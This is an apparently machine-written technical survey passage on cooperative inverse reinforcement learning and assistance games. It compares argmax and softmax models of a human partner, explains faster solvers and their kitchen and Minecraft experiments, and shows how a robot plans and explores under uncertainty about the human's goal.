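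An argmax model of R can itself create a tie. In the block game, H and R have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with H going first. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block scores 1 and each misplaced block scores −1. Suppose H wants both at the side, but a literal R gives that shape a probability of only 20%.

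If H places her block at the side, the probability R assigns to her shape rises to only one third, so R's best reply is to put its block on top. If she places hers on top, R becomes certain of the other shape and puts its block at the side. Either way, one block is right and one is wrong, for a total of 0. If H expects R to choose by argmax, she therefore has no reason to prefer the side, and R can't rely on her choice as a signal.

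The tie disappears if H expects R to choose by softmax. At β = 1, R would follow a side block with another side block 34% of the time, which makes H's side placement worth 0.68. After a block on top, R would add another on top 12% of the time, so that placement is worth −0.24. If H wants the other shape, the same calculation gives 1.76 for placing her block on top and 1.32 for placing it at the side. H's best action now depends on her goal, so a pragmatic R can infer the goal from the action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore keep softmax in H's model of R, although the robot they deploy chooses by argmax.

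## How the human's best action makes the game solvable

At each step, the imagined coordinator pairs an action for R with a rule for H that covers every θ. If H has |A_H| actions, R has |A_R| actions and there are |Θ| reward parameters, the number of pairs it can choose from is

|A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|

In a kitchen with two ingredients, each player has three actions, one for each ingredient and one for doing nothing. A rule for H assigns an action to each possible recipe, so with six recipes there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. The coordinator chooses both a rule for H and one of R's three actions, which gives it 2,187 options, while R alone has three.

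### Plans and alpha-vectors

Exact POMDP solvers work backwards from the end of the game and build conditional plans, which here branch on H's actions.

A solver scores a plan σ (sigma) with an alpha-vector, a list of the plan's expected reward in every possible hidden state. Write σ_z for the plan that σ switches to after observation z, and a for its first action. Then

α(s; σ) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′, z | s, a) · α(s′; σ_z)

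The sum runs over next states and observations. Malik and colleagues use a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. The hidden state s includes θ, so a plan's alpha-vector lists how well the plan does for each thing H might want. The plan's value under a belief b is the average of its alpha-vector, weighted by b. For each belief, the solver picks the plan with the highest average, and discards ("prunes") plans that are never the best.

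The coordinator's problem is hard to solve because there are so many plans. If a solver has N plans for the remaining steps, |A| possible actions and |Z| possible observations, it can build |A| · N^|Z| plans that are one step longer. With two ingredients and two recipes, the coordinator has 27 options (|A| = 27) and H's action can take three values (|Z| = 3), so there are 27 one-step plans and 27 · 27³ = 531,441 two-step plans. If the solver only had to choose R's actions, there would be 3 one-step plans and 81 two-step plans. *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach* (2023) points out that POMDP algorithms can in principle solve a coordinator's problem, but that even single-agent POMDPs are hard to solve.

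### The modified Bellman update

A Bellman update carries values back by one time step. Malik and colleagues changed it into a four-step calculation in which the solver no longer searches over H's rules.

1. Fix a conditional plan σ for R. It specifies R's action now, a_R, and R's reply to each action H might take.
2. For every state and every θ, compute H's Q-values from that plan:
 Q_H(s, a_H; σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α(s′; σ_{a_H})
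3. Assume that H takes the action with the highest Q-value.
4. Carry that value back:
 α(s; σ) = R(s) + γ · max Q_H(s, a_H; σ), taken over H's actions

The second step is possible because H knows θ and knows from the plan how R will reply, so her only uncertainty is about which state comes next. Q_H leaves out R(s) and γ, but neither affects which action is best.

The kitchen example with bread, meat and tomatoes shows how the update works. Suppose the game lasts two steps and γ is 0.95. In one possible plan, R prepares meat first and bread second, whatever H does. The table gives H's Q-values for her first action under this plan.

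| H's first action | If she wants soup | If she wants a sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 0.95 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.95 |
| Bread | 0 | 0.95 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |

If H wants soup and starts with tomatoes, she can add more tomatoes while R adds bread, and the soup is ready. If she starts with bread, R's bread is one unit too many. If she wants a sandwich, she can wait and then add bread, or add bread and then wait. The largest value in each column is 0.95. Discounting it by one more step gives the plan an alpha-vector with a value of 0.9025 for both soup and a sandwich.

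Suppose R prepares tomatoes first and meat second. H can still complete a soup, so that entry is also 0.9025. The tomatoes rule out a sandwich, so the other entry is 0. At even odds, this plan is worth 0.451, while the first plan is worth 0.9025. The second plan is never better than the first, so the solver can discard it.

The first plan earns the maximum even though R ignores everything H does, because H supplies whatever is missing. The pair can therefore succeed in this smallest version of the game without R learning which meal H wants. R does need to learn this when different recipes require different contributions from it.

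### Why the update loses nothing when H is rational

Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with this update finds an optimal policy for R in any CIRL game, provided H always takes her best action. Their proof relies on the update never discarding H's best action. We can also see this by considering what the coordinator would do once R's plan is fixed.

The coordinator wants a rule δ (delta), which gives H an action δ(θ) for each θ. In a given world state, it wants the rule with the highest average Q-value under the belief b. Each δ(θ) appears in only one term of that average, so the coordinator can choose each one separately:

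max over δ of Σ b(θ) · Q_H(θ, δ(θ); σ) = Σ b(θ) · max over a of Q_H(θ, a; σ)

With three actions and six recipes, computing the left side means comparing 3^6 = 729 rules, while the right side needs only 6 × 3 = 18 Q-values. The solver then compares all of R's plans, each paired with H's best response to it, so the best pair is always among the candidates.

The separation works only because R's replies are fixed during this calculation. If R revised its replies whenever H's rule changed, changing what H does when she wants soup would affect how R interpreted the same action when she wants a sandwich, so the terms would depend on one another. The solver accounts for this interaction when it compares plans for R.

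### How much time it saves

Malik and colleagues proved that the update reduces the time and memory needed for a single step of value iteration by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. They also measured how long each method took to find R's optimal policy in kitchens with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
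| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

The modified update was about 63 times faster with two recipes and about 3,500 times faster with three. These ratios exceed the single-step factors of 9 and 27, as expected when the savings compound over several steps. With four or more recipes, the standard method used up the machine's 16 GB of memory.

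The number of plans roughly predicts this pattern. Adding a third recipe multiplies the number of two-step plans for the coordinator by 81, and the measured time rose by a factor of 89. With four recipes, the coordinator would have about 3.5 billion two-step plans. In the modified method, the number of plans for R doesn't depend on the number of recipes. Adding recipes only requires evaluating each plan for more values of θ, so the time grows slowly.

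Adding ingredients makes the problem harder for both methods. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Each new ingredient gives both R and H another action, and every plan for R must specify a reply to each of H's actions. Before any pruning, going from two ingredients to three raises the number of three-step plans for R from about 1.6 million to about 4.4 trillion. With the modified update, the computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters, but the number of plans still grows with each ingredient. In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe planning over R's beliefs as intractable at run time.

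### Approximate solvers

For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the same idea into two approximate POMDP solvers. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) saves work by keeping alpha-vectors for only a sample of beliefs, which it expands by simulating the game. The adapted version computes H's Q-values at every update, as the exact method does. Its error is at most

(R_max − R_min) · ε / (1 − γ)²

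where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and ε is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest belief in the sample. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, this comes to 400ε. The bound shows that the method converges as the sample becomes denser, but it promises little in the kitchen game unless the beliefs are very closely spaced.

The practical results were better than the bound suggests. Given an hour, both versions of PBVI reached the maximum value of 0.9025 with three and four ingredients. The adapted version also reached it with five, six and seven, while the standard version found a solution worth 0 with five. In a separate test with four recipes, the adapted version reached 0.679 and the standard version 0.451. These are about three quarters and half of the maximum, which would fit solutions that get three and two of the four recipes right.

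The second solver, partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), builds a tree of possible futures by simulation. Each simulation first draws a θ from R's belief. The adapted version keeps a running estimate of H's Q-values for each θ at every point in the tree, and chooses H's simulated action using the estimates for the drawn θ. At first these estimates are poor, so the simulated H behaves poorly. The search adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, so it keeps sampling all of them. Malik and colleagues prove that with enough exploration the estimates converge to the correct values.

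They compared this with ordinary POMCP and with FV-POMCP, a tree search designed for teams whose members can see one another's actions. With four ingredients and four recipes, the average values after 30,000 simulations were:

| Solver | Value |
|---|---|
| Adapted POMCP | 0.631 ± 0.221 |
| FV-POMCP | 0.511 ± 0.124 |
| POMCP | 0.429 ± 0.183 |

The coordinator has 5⁴ · 5 = 3,125 options per step in this game, so if ordinary POMCP divided its simulations equally, it could try each opening option fewer than ten times. R alone has only five options, so the same split would give each one 6,000 simulations. But the spreads overlap heavily, so these three numbers are weak evidence that the adapted solver is better.

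The difference between the methods was clearer in larger games. With two recipes and six or seven ingredients, only the adapted solver solved the game within 30,000 simulations. In a second test, H and R took turns driving a rover around a five-by-five grid to sample rocks whose scientific value only H knew. Once R could move more than one square per turn, the other two solvers ran out of memory almost immediately. With two squares per turn, the adapted solver found a policy in under two hours.

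### The saving comes from what H knows

The update takes a max over H's actions, and the coordinator in the slow method also looks for the best action for H under every θ. Both methods therefore rely on the argmax assumption, so it does not by itself make the game solvable. The slow method is slow because it searches over complete rules instead of finding the best action for each θ separately.

The reverse test is to keep the separation and drop argmax. Malik and colleagues do this by replacing the max with an average over H's actions:

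α(s; σ) = R(s) + γ · Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) · Q_H(s, a_H; σ)

Here π_H gives the probability of each action, for example by softmax. The paper states that value iteration has the same time and memory complexity with this update as with the max. With three actions and six recipes, the solver computes the same 18 Q-values for each plan and world state under either update, then takes the largest value or a weighted average for each recipe. The exponential reduction in computation therefore comes from H knowing θ, which lets the solver work out her behaviour one θ at a time.

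Research on other cooperative games supports this explanation. Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet (2020), in *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing*, study two agents, only one of which has access to everything the other sees and does. Neither agent knows the full state of the world. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, extend the idea to a chain of agents where each knows everything the one below it knows. Their solver chooses an action for the least-informed agent first, then moves up the chain. They prove that it can choose for one agent at a time without losing optimality, which reduces complexity exponentially.

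In a CIRL game, R is at the bottom of a chain of two. The modified update follows the same order, fixing R's plan and then finding H's response. These results also refine the explanation by showing that the better-informed player need not know everything, as long as she knows whatever the other player knows. If R had a private sensor, H could no longer predict R's reply exactly, and the solver would have to search for both players' rules together. Peralez and colleagues note that when players have separate private information, even a single step of this search is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This holds even if the players always choose their best actions, so argmax alone does not make a game tractable.

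### What argmax still buys

The simplest advantage is that argmax has no β. A designer who uses softmax has to estimate β from data or guess it.

Argmax also makes simulations less noisy. Suppose H has two actions worth 1 and 0, and β is 1. Under softmax she takes the worse action 27% of the time, so a designer would need about 2,000 simulated choices to estimate her average reward with a standard error of 0.01, while under argmax one choice is enough. These figures come from arithmetic, not an experiment, but *AssistanceZero* gives some indirect support. It attributes the failure of a standard learning algorithm partly to noise in the shared reward, which depends on the simulated human's actions as well as the assistant's. Uncertainty about the goal added to the noise, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random human choices.

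Argmax also makes a known plan easier to simulate forwards, because in a deterministic world it leaves only one path for each θ. With softmax and four possible actions, H could take 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of actions over ten steps. This doesn't reduce the exact solver's work, because it must compute the Q-values of all H's actions before it can identify the best one.

Assuming that H takes the best action also makes pruning safe. If R's reply to one of H's actions becomes more useful, the largest Q-value can't fall, so a solver can discard any continuation that is worse than another in every state. The optimality proof by Malik and colleagues relies on this. Softmax doesn't have this property, because a better continuation can lower the expected value.

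Suppose H's right action leads to a reward of 1 and her β is 5. If R gives no help after the wrong action, that action is worth 0. H takes it 0.7% of the time, and her expected reward is 0.993. If R helps her recover, so that the wrong action is worth 0.5, she takes it 7.6% of the time and her expected reward falls to 0.962. The softmax update still calculates each plan's value correctly, but ordinary pruning may discard the unhelpful reply and, with it, the best plan. Few designers would want that plan anyway, because it makes a person's mistakes more harmful in the hope that she will make fewer of them.

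In some games, argmax does lead to a much faster algorithm. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define "action-separable" games, in which no action is best for more than one goal once H takes R's likely response into account, and the players can earn as much when H has to signal her goal as they could if R had known it from the start. If H always takes a best action, R becomes certain of her goal after one move, and the rest of the game is ordinary planning with a known reward.

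The algorithm first computes how a literal robot would respond to each of H's actions, then uses these responses to find H's best actions for each goal. If two goals share a best action, or if one of those actions sacrifices reward, the algorithm reports that the game is not separable. Otherwise it returns a table that matches actions to goals. Its running time is proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|, which is 54 for six goals and three actions per player. The guarantee holds in the limit as β goes to infinity. With a finite β, H takes every action with some probability under every goal, so R is never certain of the goal and the rest of the game is no longer exactly a problem with a known reward.

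## Predicting a noisy person with a softmax over actions

A softmax model of H gives every action some probability, so R can treat an odd choice as a possible mistake rather than proof of what she wants. The formula goes back to 1959, when the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. If someone orders tea twice as often as coffee, she should still do so after the café adds juice to the menu. This principle, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, implies that each option has a fixed score and that people choose it with probability equal to its share of the total score. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) trace the robotics model back to Luce's rule, which becomes softmax when each score is the exponential of the option's reward.

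Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, repeats an argument of Luce's for using the exponential. Suppose the odds between two actions depend only on the gap d between their Q-values, through some function ψ(d). The odds of bread against tomatoes equal the odds of bread against meat times the odds of meat against tomatoes, while the gaps simply add up. So ψ must satisfy

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂)

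The only increasing functions that do this are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0. The argument needs at least three actions, because Luce's principle doesn't single out softmax when there are only two.

Softmax also follows from argmax with noise. Suppose H misjudges the value of each action by an independent random amount and then takes the action that looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, her choices follow softmax exactly. Pitis cites a 1977 proof that, with three or more options, no other distribution of independent errors satisfies Luce's principle. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) presents such "random-utility" models as alternatives to softmax, but they differ from it only when the errors have some other distribution.

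### Softmax in inverse reinforcement learning

Softmax entered IRL by two routes, one of which was Bayesian IRL. There, it gives the probability of the observed actions under a reward function R, which is the likelihood used in Bayes' rule to infer R. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) cites Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 work for this model, in which the Q-values assume optimal behaviour after the current action.

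Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the probability distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that give the same average reward as the person's observed behaviour. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) explains that this distribution is a softmax over whole paths.

According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms assume optimal behaviour, softmax over optimal Q-values, or a variant called maximal causal entropy. In that variant, the person values entropy as well as reward, so a state is worth (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q). With Q-values of 3 for bread, 2 for meat and 0 for tomatoes, and β = 1, the state is worth 3.35. The best action is worth 3, and the average over softmax choices is 2.64. The 0.71 difference between 3.35 and 2.64 is the entropy of the person's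 choice, which Pitis interprets as the value of being able to choose.

### Three equations that depend on one another

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* uses a softmax to model H's choices within the CIRL game. In this version, H sees R's action a_R before she chooses her own action a_H. She also knows or can work out R's belief b, and the noise in her choices partly represents errors in her estimate of it. The solution must satisfy three equations, in which b′ is R's belief after it sees a_H and ∝ means "proportional to".

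1. H chooses by softmax: P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))
2. R updates its belief: b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ)
3. Q-values include the future: Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a′_H, a′_R; θ)]

In the third equation, r is the immediate reward and E is an average over the next state s′ and H's next softmax choice a′_H. R's next action a′_R is its best action given b′.

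The three equations are circular. H's choice probabilities depend on her Q-values, R's new belief depends on those probabilities, and her Q-values depend on R's new belief. A fixed point is a set of Q-values, probabilities and beliefs that satisfies all three equations.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* mentions a game in which H presses a red or a blue button to tell R which object to fetch. We can add numbers to see how a fixed point works. Suppose H is equally likely to want either object, the right object is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, γ is 1 and β is 2. If we guess that R fetches the object that matches the button, the matching button has a Q-value of 1 and the other has 0, so H presses the matching button with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. When R sees her press red, its belief that she wants red rises to 88%, so it fetches the red object, as we guessed.

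The opposite convention, where red means blue, passes the same test. A third solution also passes, in which R ignores the buttons and always fetches red. H then has no reason to prefer either button and presses one at random, so R learns nothing from the press and has no reason to change. R is right only half the time.

Suppose R starts out 90% sure that H wants blue. If she presses red, R's belief in red rises from 10% to only 45%, so R should still fetch blue. The only fixed point left is the one in which R ignores the buttons. Ignoring them is sensible because always fetching blue succeeds 90% of the time, while obeying the buttons would succeed only 88%. R should follow a surprising press only if e^β exceeds the prior odds against it. With a large enough β, H can overrule any prior belief short of certainty.

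A single exchange of this kind always has at least one fixed point. Softmax maximises H's average Q-value plus 1/β times the entropy of her choice. R's reply doesn't affect that entropy directly, so H and R are in effect maximising the same total. R has a finite number of reply plans, so some pairing of a plan with H's softmax response gives the highest total. Neither H nor R can raise that total alone, so the pair is a fixed point. A designer can also find a fixed point by alternately updating H's probabilities and R's replies, although the search may stop at a poor one, such as one where R ignores the buttons.

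### Solving the game backwards

In a longer game, working backwards from the end keeps the circular dependence from linking every step to every other, which would make it much harder to resolve. No rewards follow the last step, so H's Q-values there are just the immediate rewards and don't depend on R's updated belief. Softmax converts these Q-values into probabilities for her actions, and R picks the action with the highest average reward. This gives the value of the last step for every state and belief.

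One step earlier, the solver has already computed the value of each possible next belief, so it only has to find mutually consistent belief updates and choice probabilities for the current step. It then stores the results and moves back another step, solving many small circular problems instead of one large one.

The belief update depends on the values the solver is computing, so it can't be specified in advance as it is in an ordinary POMDP. Beliefs also vary continuously, so *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* solves its small example on a finite set of beliefs.

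### Cooking with a noisy partner

The example is a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. Spinach can be absent or chopped, tomatoes can be absent, chopped or puréed, and bread can be absent, sliced or toasted. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Both players can slice and chop, but only R can purée and toast.

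In one game, H wants soup and R initially believes she wants salad. H takes the same actions with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, including waiting on her second turn. The literal robot doesn't learn enough from the wait and fails to make soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that H would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it concludes that she wants soup.

The main experiment used four recipes, each equally likely at the start. The table gives the probability that the players made the right meal. In the literal row, H acts as an expert who ignores what R will infer.

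| Solution | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Rational H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal inference (IRL) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Pragmatic-pedagogic (CIRL) | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The right meal is worth 1 and any other outcome 0, so given one action that guarantees success and one that guarantees failure, H would choose failure 27% of the time at β = 1, 7.6% at β = 2.5 and 0.7% at β = 5. At β = 1, both solutions do about as well as guessing among the four recipes. The CIRL solution has its largest advantage at β = 5, where it succeeds more than twice as often as the literal solution. At β = 2.5, the CIRL solution does about as well as the literal solution does with a perfectly rational H.

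These conditions favour CIRL because the simulated H behaves exactly as R's model predicts and R knows her β. As in the other kitchen experiments, the comparison also changes both H and R at once.

### Estimating β

A designer can estimate β by watching someone do a task whose goal is known. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the β that makes the observed choices most probable. For softmax, this β makes the model's average Q-value match the average Q-value of the person's choices.

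Suppose H wants a sandwich and faces the same choice ten times, with Q-values of 3 for bread, 2 for meat and 0 for tomatoes. If she picks bread eight times and meat twice, the average Q-value of her choices is 2.8, which gives an estimated β of about 1.54. If she picks bread all ten times, there is no finite estimate, because a larger β always fits better. Ten perfect choices are still weak evidence that she never makes mistakes, as argmax assumes, because someone with a β of 1.54 would pick bread ten times in a row about 13% of the time.

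β depends on the units of the reward, so even unlimited data would not determine it without them. If a designer estimated β with rewards in pounds, the estimate would be a hundred times too large for the same rewards in pence.

A single β may also be too simple. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one β for how well a person chooses a plan and another for how well she carries it out, so its model can represent someone who plans well but acts clumsily, or the reverse.

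### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Softmax also assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose two routes around a table are equally good and H always goes left out of habit. After watching her go left ten times, a robot that knows her goal and uses softmax will still give the right-hand route a 50% probability. A robot that doesn't know her goal may infer from her habit that she dislikes something on the right.

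*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) applies softmax to whole policies instead of individual paths. H might follow a "go left" or a "go right" policy, and the robot keeps a belief about which. Her past actions then help predict her next one, even when her goal is known. The method still assumes she is close to optimal, so it may fail for someone who performs very badly.

### Counting the same option twice

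Luce's principle also causes the best-known fault of softmax. Suppose options A and B are equally good, so H chooses each half the time. If a designer adds a second copy of B, softmax gives each of the three options a probability of one third, whatever the value of β. The total probability of choosing B rises from 50% to 67%, although H has gained no new choice.

If A's Q-value is higher than B's by D, then k copies of B have a total probability of k / (k + exp(βD)). This is the same as one copy of B with a Q-value higher by log(k)/β. At β = 1, adding a second copy of B has the same effect as raising its Q-value by about 0.69.

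Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after the example of a town that paints half of its buses a new colour, which shouldn't change how many people drive. Pitis gives a modern case in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the paraphrases a total probability of 91%.

Bobu and colleagues argue that the problem is especially serious for paths through space, since almost every path has many near-copies. A path with many similar alternatives has a low probability under softmax even if it is good, so the robot learns too little from a demonstration of it, and it may learn too much from a demonstration of a path with few similar alternatives.

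Their alternative, LESS, divides each path's softmax score by a measure of how many paths are similar to it. Three identical paths on the right then count as one. Similarity depends on features that the designer has to choose, such as the distance to an obstacle.

An online study tested this using the answers of 77 people who chose routes around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group had one good route on the left and three similar ones on the right. Softmax predicted that 23% of this group would go left, LESS predicted 47.5%, and 41% actually did.

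Bobu and colleagues report that this result differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. They treat the 47.5% as exact in their test, though it comes from only 40 people. If we allow for the uncertainty in both groups, the difference from softmax falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p is about 0.08). The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published test suggests.

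Twelve people showed a real robot arm how to carry a coffee mug, and the experimenters checked whether the robot's conclusions changed when they compared the demonstrations with different random samples of paths. In two of the three tasks, LESS was generally more consistent when the robot learned from one demonstration at a time. Softmax was more consistent, however, when the robot learned from all twelve together.

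Another remedy is the nested logit model from economics, which groups similar options and applies softmax first to the groups and then within the chosen group. A second parameter, μ, controls how much adding options to a group raises the probability of choosing that group. With one route on the left and three equally good ones on the right, H goes left with probability 1 / (1 + 3^(μ/β)). This is 25% when μ equals β, as in ordinary softmax, and approaches 50% as μ approaches zero. The designer still has to decide which options belong together and must estimate two parameters instead of one.

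### Ten to the power of 400 possible houses

The 2025 paper *AssistanceZero* applies assistance games to a much larger problem, in which a robot helps a person build a house in Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with more than 20,000 possible actions. Only H can see the plan of the house. The reward is 1 for each correct block and −1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so R can't store a separate probability for each.

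A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which actions R should consider, how much reward will follow, which type of block belongs in each position, and what H will do next. Its prediction about the blocks serves as R's belief about θ.

R plans with a tree search that selects actions differently for the two players. For R, the search takes the argmax of the estimated Q-value plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. For H, it samples an action from the network's predicted distribution. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted block types. In training, R then chooses each action with probability proportional to the number of times the search tried it, raised to the power 1.5, so its final choice is not a strict argmax.

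*AssistanceZero* fixes a model of H and trains R to respond to it, instead of looking for an equilibrium as the 2017 solution does. In this model, H's actions depend only on the state of the world and the house she wants, not on R's belief. The paper justifies this by citing the original CIRL result, but that result allows her best action to depend on R's belief as well.

### Which model of the person works best?

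The experimenters compared eight models of H. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward. One used the PPO algorithm with a small entropy bonus, which makes it approximately a softmax model. The other used AlphaZero, a system originally developed for board games. Three others imitated recordings of real players, and the last three used piKL, which combines imitation with a tree search for higher reward.

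The recordings covered 18 building sessions by five people. In half of them the person built alone, and in the rest an experienced player helped. The table compares the two reward-based models with the imitation and piKL models that used all the recordings. Cross entropy measures how poorly a model predicts what people do, so lower is better.

| Model of H | Cross entropy, person alone | House completed in 10 min | House completed in 20 min |
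|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (approximate softmax) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

PPO predicts people badly. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, PPO does worse than a model that gives 20,000 actions equal probability, which would score 9.9. Imitation predicts individual actions well, but its small errors build up and it finishes too little of the house. piKL predicts almost as well and builds at a more human pace.

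This is evidence against one approximately softmax model, but it doesn't rule out softmax at other values of β. The experimenters adjusted piKL to balance accurate predictions against building at a human speed, while the paper lists only one entropy setting for PPO. A noisier version might have predicted people better, though it would still have lacked the habits that the imitation models could learn from the recordings.

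The choice of model also affected how well R could help. The experimenters trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with PPO or AlphaZero did worst. When paired with the chosen piKL model, the final assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks H had to place or break from 245 to 179.

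Sixteen people then built houses alone and with three assistants: the *AssistanceZero* assistant, an expert human player, and an AI that had learned by imitating a human assistant. They rated the *AssistanceZero* assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the *AssistanceZero* assistant than when they built alone. Participants were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. After a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke the other misplaced blocks itself.

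## How the robot chooses its own action

A designer has to guess how H chooses, but can program R to take whichever action has the highest expected value. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* gives the rule as

a_R* = argmax Σ b(θ) · P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ), taken over R's actions a_R

The sum runs over every possible θ and every action H might take in reply.

R's choice of action can depend on how it models H's reply. Suppose one of R's actions lets H choose between outcomes worth 3 and 1, while another yields 2.8 whatever she does. At β = 1, H picks the better outcome 88% of the time, so the first action is worth 2.76 on average and R should take the second. If R modelled H by argmax, it would expect 3 from the first action and take that instead.

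### Acting alone after learning

Once H stops acting and R has nothing more to learn, R should maximize reward as if θ were equal to its mean under R's belief, by the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned earlier.

In the office-supplies game, the best policy for the mean θ is also the best on average over R's belief. Any policy R follows produces some expected number of paperclips, P, and staples, S, so for a given θ its expected reward is θP + (1 − θ)S. This is a straight line in θ, so its average over the belief equals its value at the mean θ.

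The argument requires that P and S not depend on θ. They would depend on it if R could still learn, because R would then make more paperclips in the cases where H wanted them. The reward must also be linear in θ. If a designer in the kitchen example labels a sandwich 0 and soup 1, a mean label of 0.55 doesn't describe any meal, so R should average the rewards instead of the labels. Averaging the rewards works for any reward function as long as R has nothing more to learn.

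### Three ways to act on the same belief

Suppose R assigns 55% probability to H wanting only paperclips (θ = 1) and 45% to her wanting only staples (θ = 0). As before, R can make 50 of each item or 90 of one. It might maximise expected reward, act on the most probable θ, or sample a θ from its belief and act on that.

| Rule | R makes | Average if θ = 1 | Average if θ = 0 | Overall average | Worst outcome |
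|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected reward | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Most probable θ | 90 paperclips | 90 | 0 | 49.5 | 0 |
| Sampled θ | 90 paperclips (55%) or 90 staples (45%) | 49.5 | 40.5 | 45.45 | 0 |

A sampled θ matches the true one with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, and a match gives a reward of 90. Acting on the most probable θ lowers the average reward by only 0.5, but 45% of the time it gives H nothing she wants. A robot that first settles on one value of θ will never make the mixed batch, because that batch is not the best choice for either value.

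Maximising expected reward doesn't always protect H from the worst case. Once R's belief in θ = 1 exceeds 5/9 (about 55.6%), 90 paperclips are better on average than the mixed batch. At 60%, they earn 54 on average, so R makes them despite a 40% chance of earning nothing. Hadfield-Menell uses a distribution over possible objectives to support risk-averse planning, which gives up some average reward to avoid bad outcomes.

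### When R can still learn

Now let R make ten deliveries, starting from the same belief. Suppose H reacts visibly only to an all-staples delivery, which she keeps if she wants staples and returns otherwise. After one such delivery, R knows θ and can earn 90 in every later round. The table gives the value of each first delivery, assuming R plans optimally afterwards.

| First delivery | Expected reward this round | Expected total over ten rounds |
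|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 40.5 | 850.5 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 810.5 |
| 90 paperclips | 49.5 | 810 |

Staples are the worst choice for the first round, but they give R the highest expected total over the whole game. Their Q-value includes the 810 that R can earn once it knows θ, so argmax selects this experiment without added randomness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the shared reward gives R an incentive to learn even though learning is not a separate objective. If R had a one-in-ten chance of picking its first delivery at random, its expected total would fall by about 2.7.

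If R looks only one step ahead, it ranks the deliveries by the first column. It makes 50 of each, learns nothing, and repeats the same choice until the game ends with a total of 500.

A longer horizon doesn't fix this if R assumes that its belief will never change. R then expects 500 from ten mixed deliveries and 490.5 from starting with staples, so it still chooses the mixed batch. It also chooses the mixed batch if it assumes that it will know θ from the second round onwards whatever it does, because this adds the same 810 to all three options. R has to work out which of its actions will change its belief. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* includes this in R's planning, and stresses that its rule therefore doesn't imply "certainty equivalence", which means acting as though the current best estimate were true.

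### Sampling one possibility at a time

Planning over every future belief is usually too expensive. Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling after a method from 1933, is a cheaper way to explore. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, study an agent that acts in the same unknown MDP over many episodes of fixed length. At the start of each episode, the agent

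1. updates its belief about the MDP,
2. draws one MDP at random from that belief,
3. computes the best policy for the MDP it drew, and
4. follows that policy until the episode ends.

The agent tries each policy with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one. It explores widely while it is uncertain and less as evidence accumulates. In an assistance game, R could draw a θ instead of a whole MDP.

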